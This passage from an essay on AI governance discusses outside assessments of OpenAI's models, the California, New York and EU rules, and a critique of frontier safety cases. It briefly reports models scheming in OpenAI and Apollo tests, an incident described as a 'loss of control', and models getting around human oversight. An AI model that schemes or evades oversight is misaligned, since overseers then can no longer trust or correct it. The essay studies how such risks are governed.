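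Greater access would not remove every difficulty. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident on site for a total of six days. They had the kind of material that Barrett's team lacked, but not enough time to read it all. Mother Jones reports that the volume led them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

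The agreements also don't cover some of the most important questions. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The assessors can criticise the evidence behind a safety case, and their criticism may change what OpenAI does, but none of the announced terms lets them stop a training run or a release.

This arrangement is almost the reverse of Boeing's, where the people acting for the FAA had inside knowledge and formal authority but were paid by the company. Transluce and METR take no money from OpenAI, but they see only what OpenAI agrees to show them and have no authority over the result. OpenAI also chose its own assessors, unlike the plants in the Gujarat experiment that were assigned auditors. Nobody outside the company can easily repeat a test on an unreleased model.

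### Whether anyone outside can refuse

OpenAI says that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

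Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. The state can seek penalties if they do not comply, but the act does not require them to submit a safety case for approval. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach, based on disclosure and reporting. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

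The European Union has stronger powers. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models already apply, unlike its duties on high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice must also send the European Commission a report on each such model and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them.

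OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian and the European rules. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

None of these laws requires an outside body to accept a frontier safety case before the developer can release the model. The Commission's power to withdraw a model comes closest, but the Commission has to find grounds for using it, whereas an offshore operator may not start until the regulator accepts its safety case. With frontier models, then, an outside body has to show that something is wrong. Lawsuits can also punish a company and deter others, but they usually begin after the harm. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss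 of control".

Inside OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee is the closest thing to an independent body that can refuse a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee will also have the assessors' unredacted findings, at least from Transluce. But it is part of OpenAI's own governance, so its power to refuse does not extend to anyone who represents the public.

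### What older industries would add

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that frontier developers and the researchers who advise them use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. These researchers usually justify safety cases by citing their use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this comparison gives them no support unless they also adopt those industries' techniques. This is a fair point, although, as Habli has conceded, the evidence from those industries is itself poor.

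Their main complaint is that proposals for frontier safety cases mostly concern the moment of deployment, when the developer tests whether a finished model does anything dangerous. In the older industries, engineers are supposed to start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made over many years, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. For an AI model, the earlier decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a design whose reasoning people cannot follow.

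Feakins and colleagues therefore object to splitting the work into pieces such as a separate "pretraining safety case", since choices at one stage affect the risks at the next. They also read Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute as suggesting that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They disagree, and think a more capable model needs a more careful organisation. Barrett's team similarly argued in its third counter-case that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation that made it.

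Another complaint is that some proposals consider only catastrophes, which one of them defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when it can do that much damage. In ordinary safety engineering, a hazard is any potential source of harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers would therefore record the bad goals in the hazard log, which tracks hazards and what has been done about them, and assess severity separately. This makes it harder to leave a hazard out by defining it as too small.

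The developer then tries to eliminate each hazard, or to reduce the risk if elimination is impossible. Feakins and colleagues use the example of a model that has learned about chemical and biological weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove every relevant text, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds further safeguards. Some risk will remain, and a named "risk owner" has to accept it or pay for more work.

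In tests by OpenAI and Apollo, a training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The risk owner still has to work out what the smaller figure means in use. If a model handled a million tasks a day (an invented volume) and schemed in 1 per cent of them, it would scheme in 10,000 tasks a day. The rate in ordinary work may be far lower, because the tests were designed to provoke scheming. Most of the 10,000 cases might also be harmless, so the owner would need to know how many could hurt someone.

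Feakins and colleagues suggest using the British ALARP test to decide when to stop reducing a risk. They say ALARP eases the difficulty that the severity of human extinction might count as infinite, but that seems wrong. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no cost could be grossly disproportionate and the developer could never stop. ALARP can help only after someone has put a finite value on the harm or decided what probability of it is tolerable, and Feakins and colleagues do not say who should do that.

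They ask who would choose the relevant hazards if a regulator assessed safety cases, but leave the design of the necessary institutions to future research. Until those institutions exist, the risk owner at a frontier developer would be one of its own employees, who would accept a risk on behalf of people who have had no say in it.
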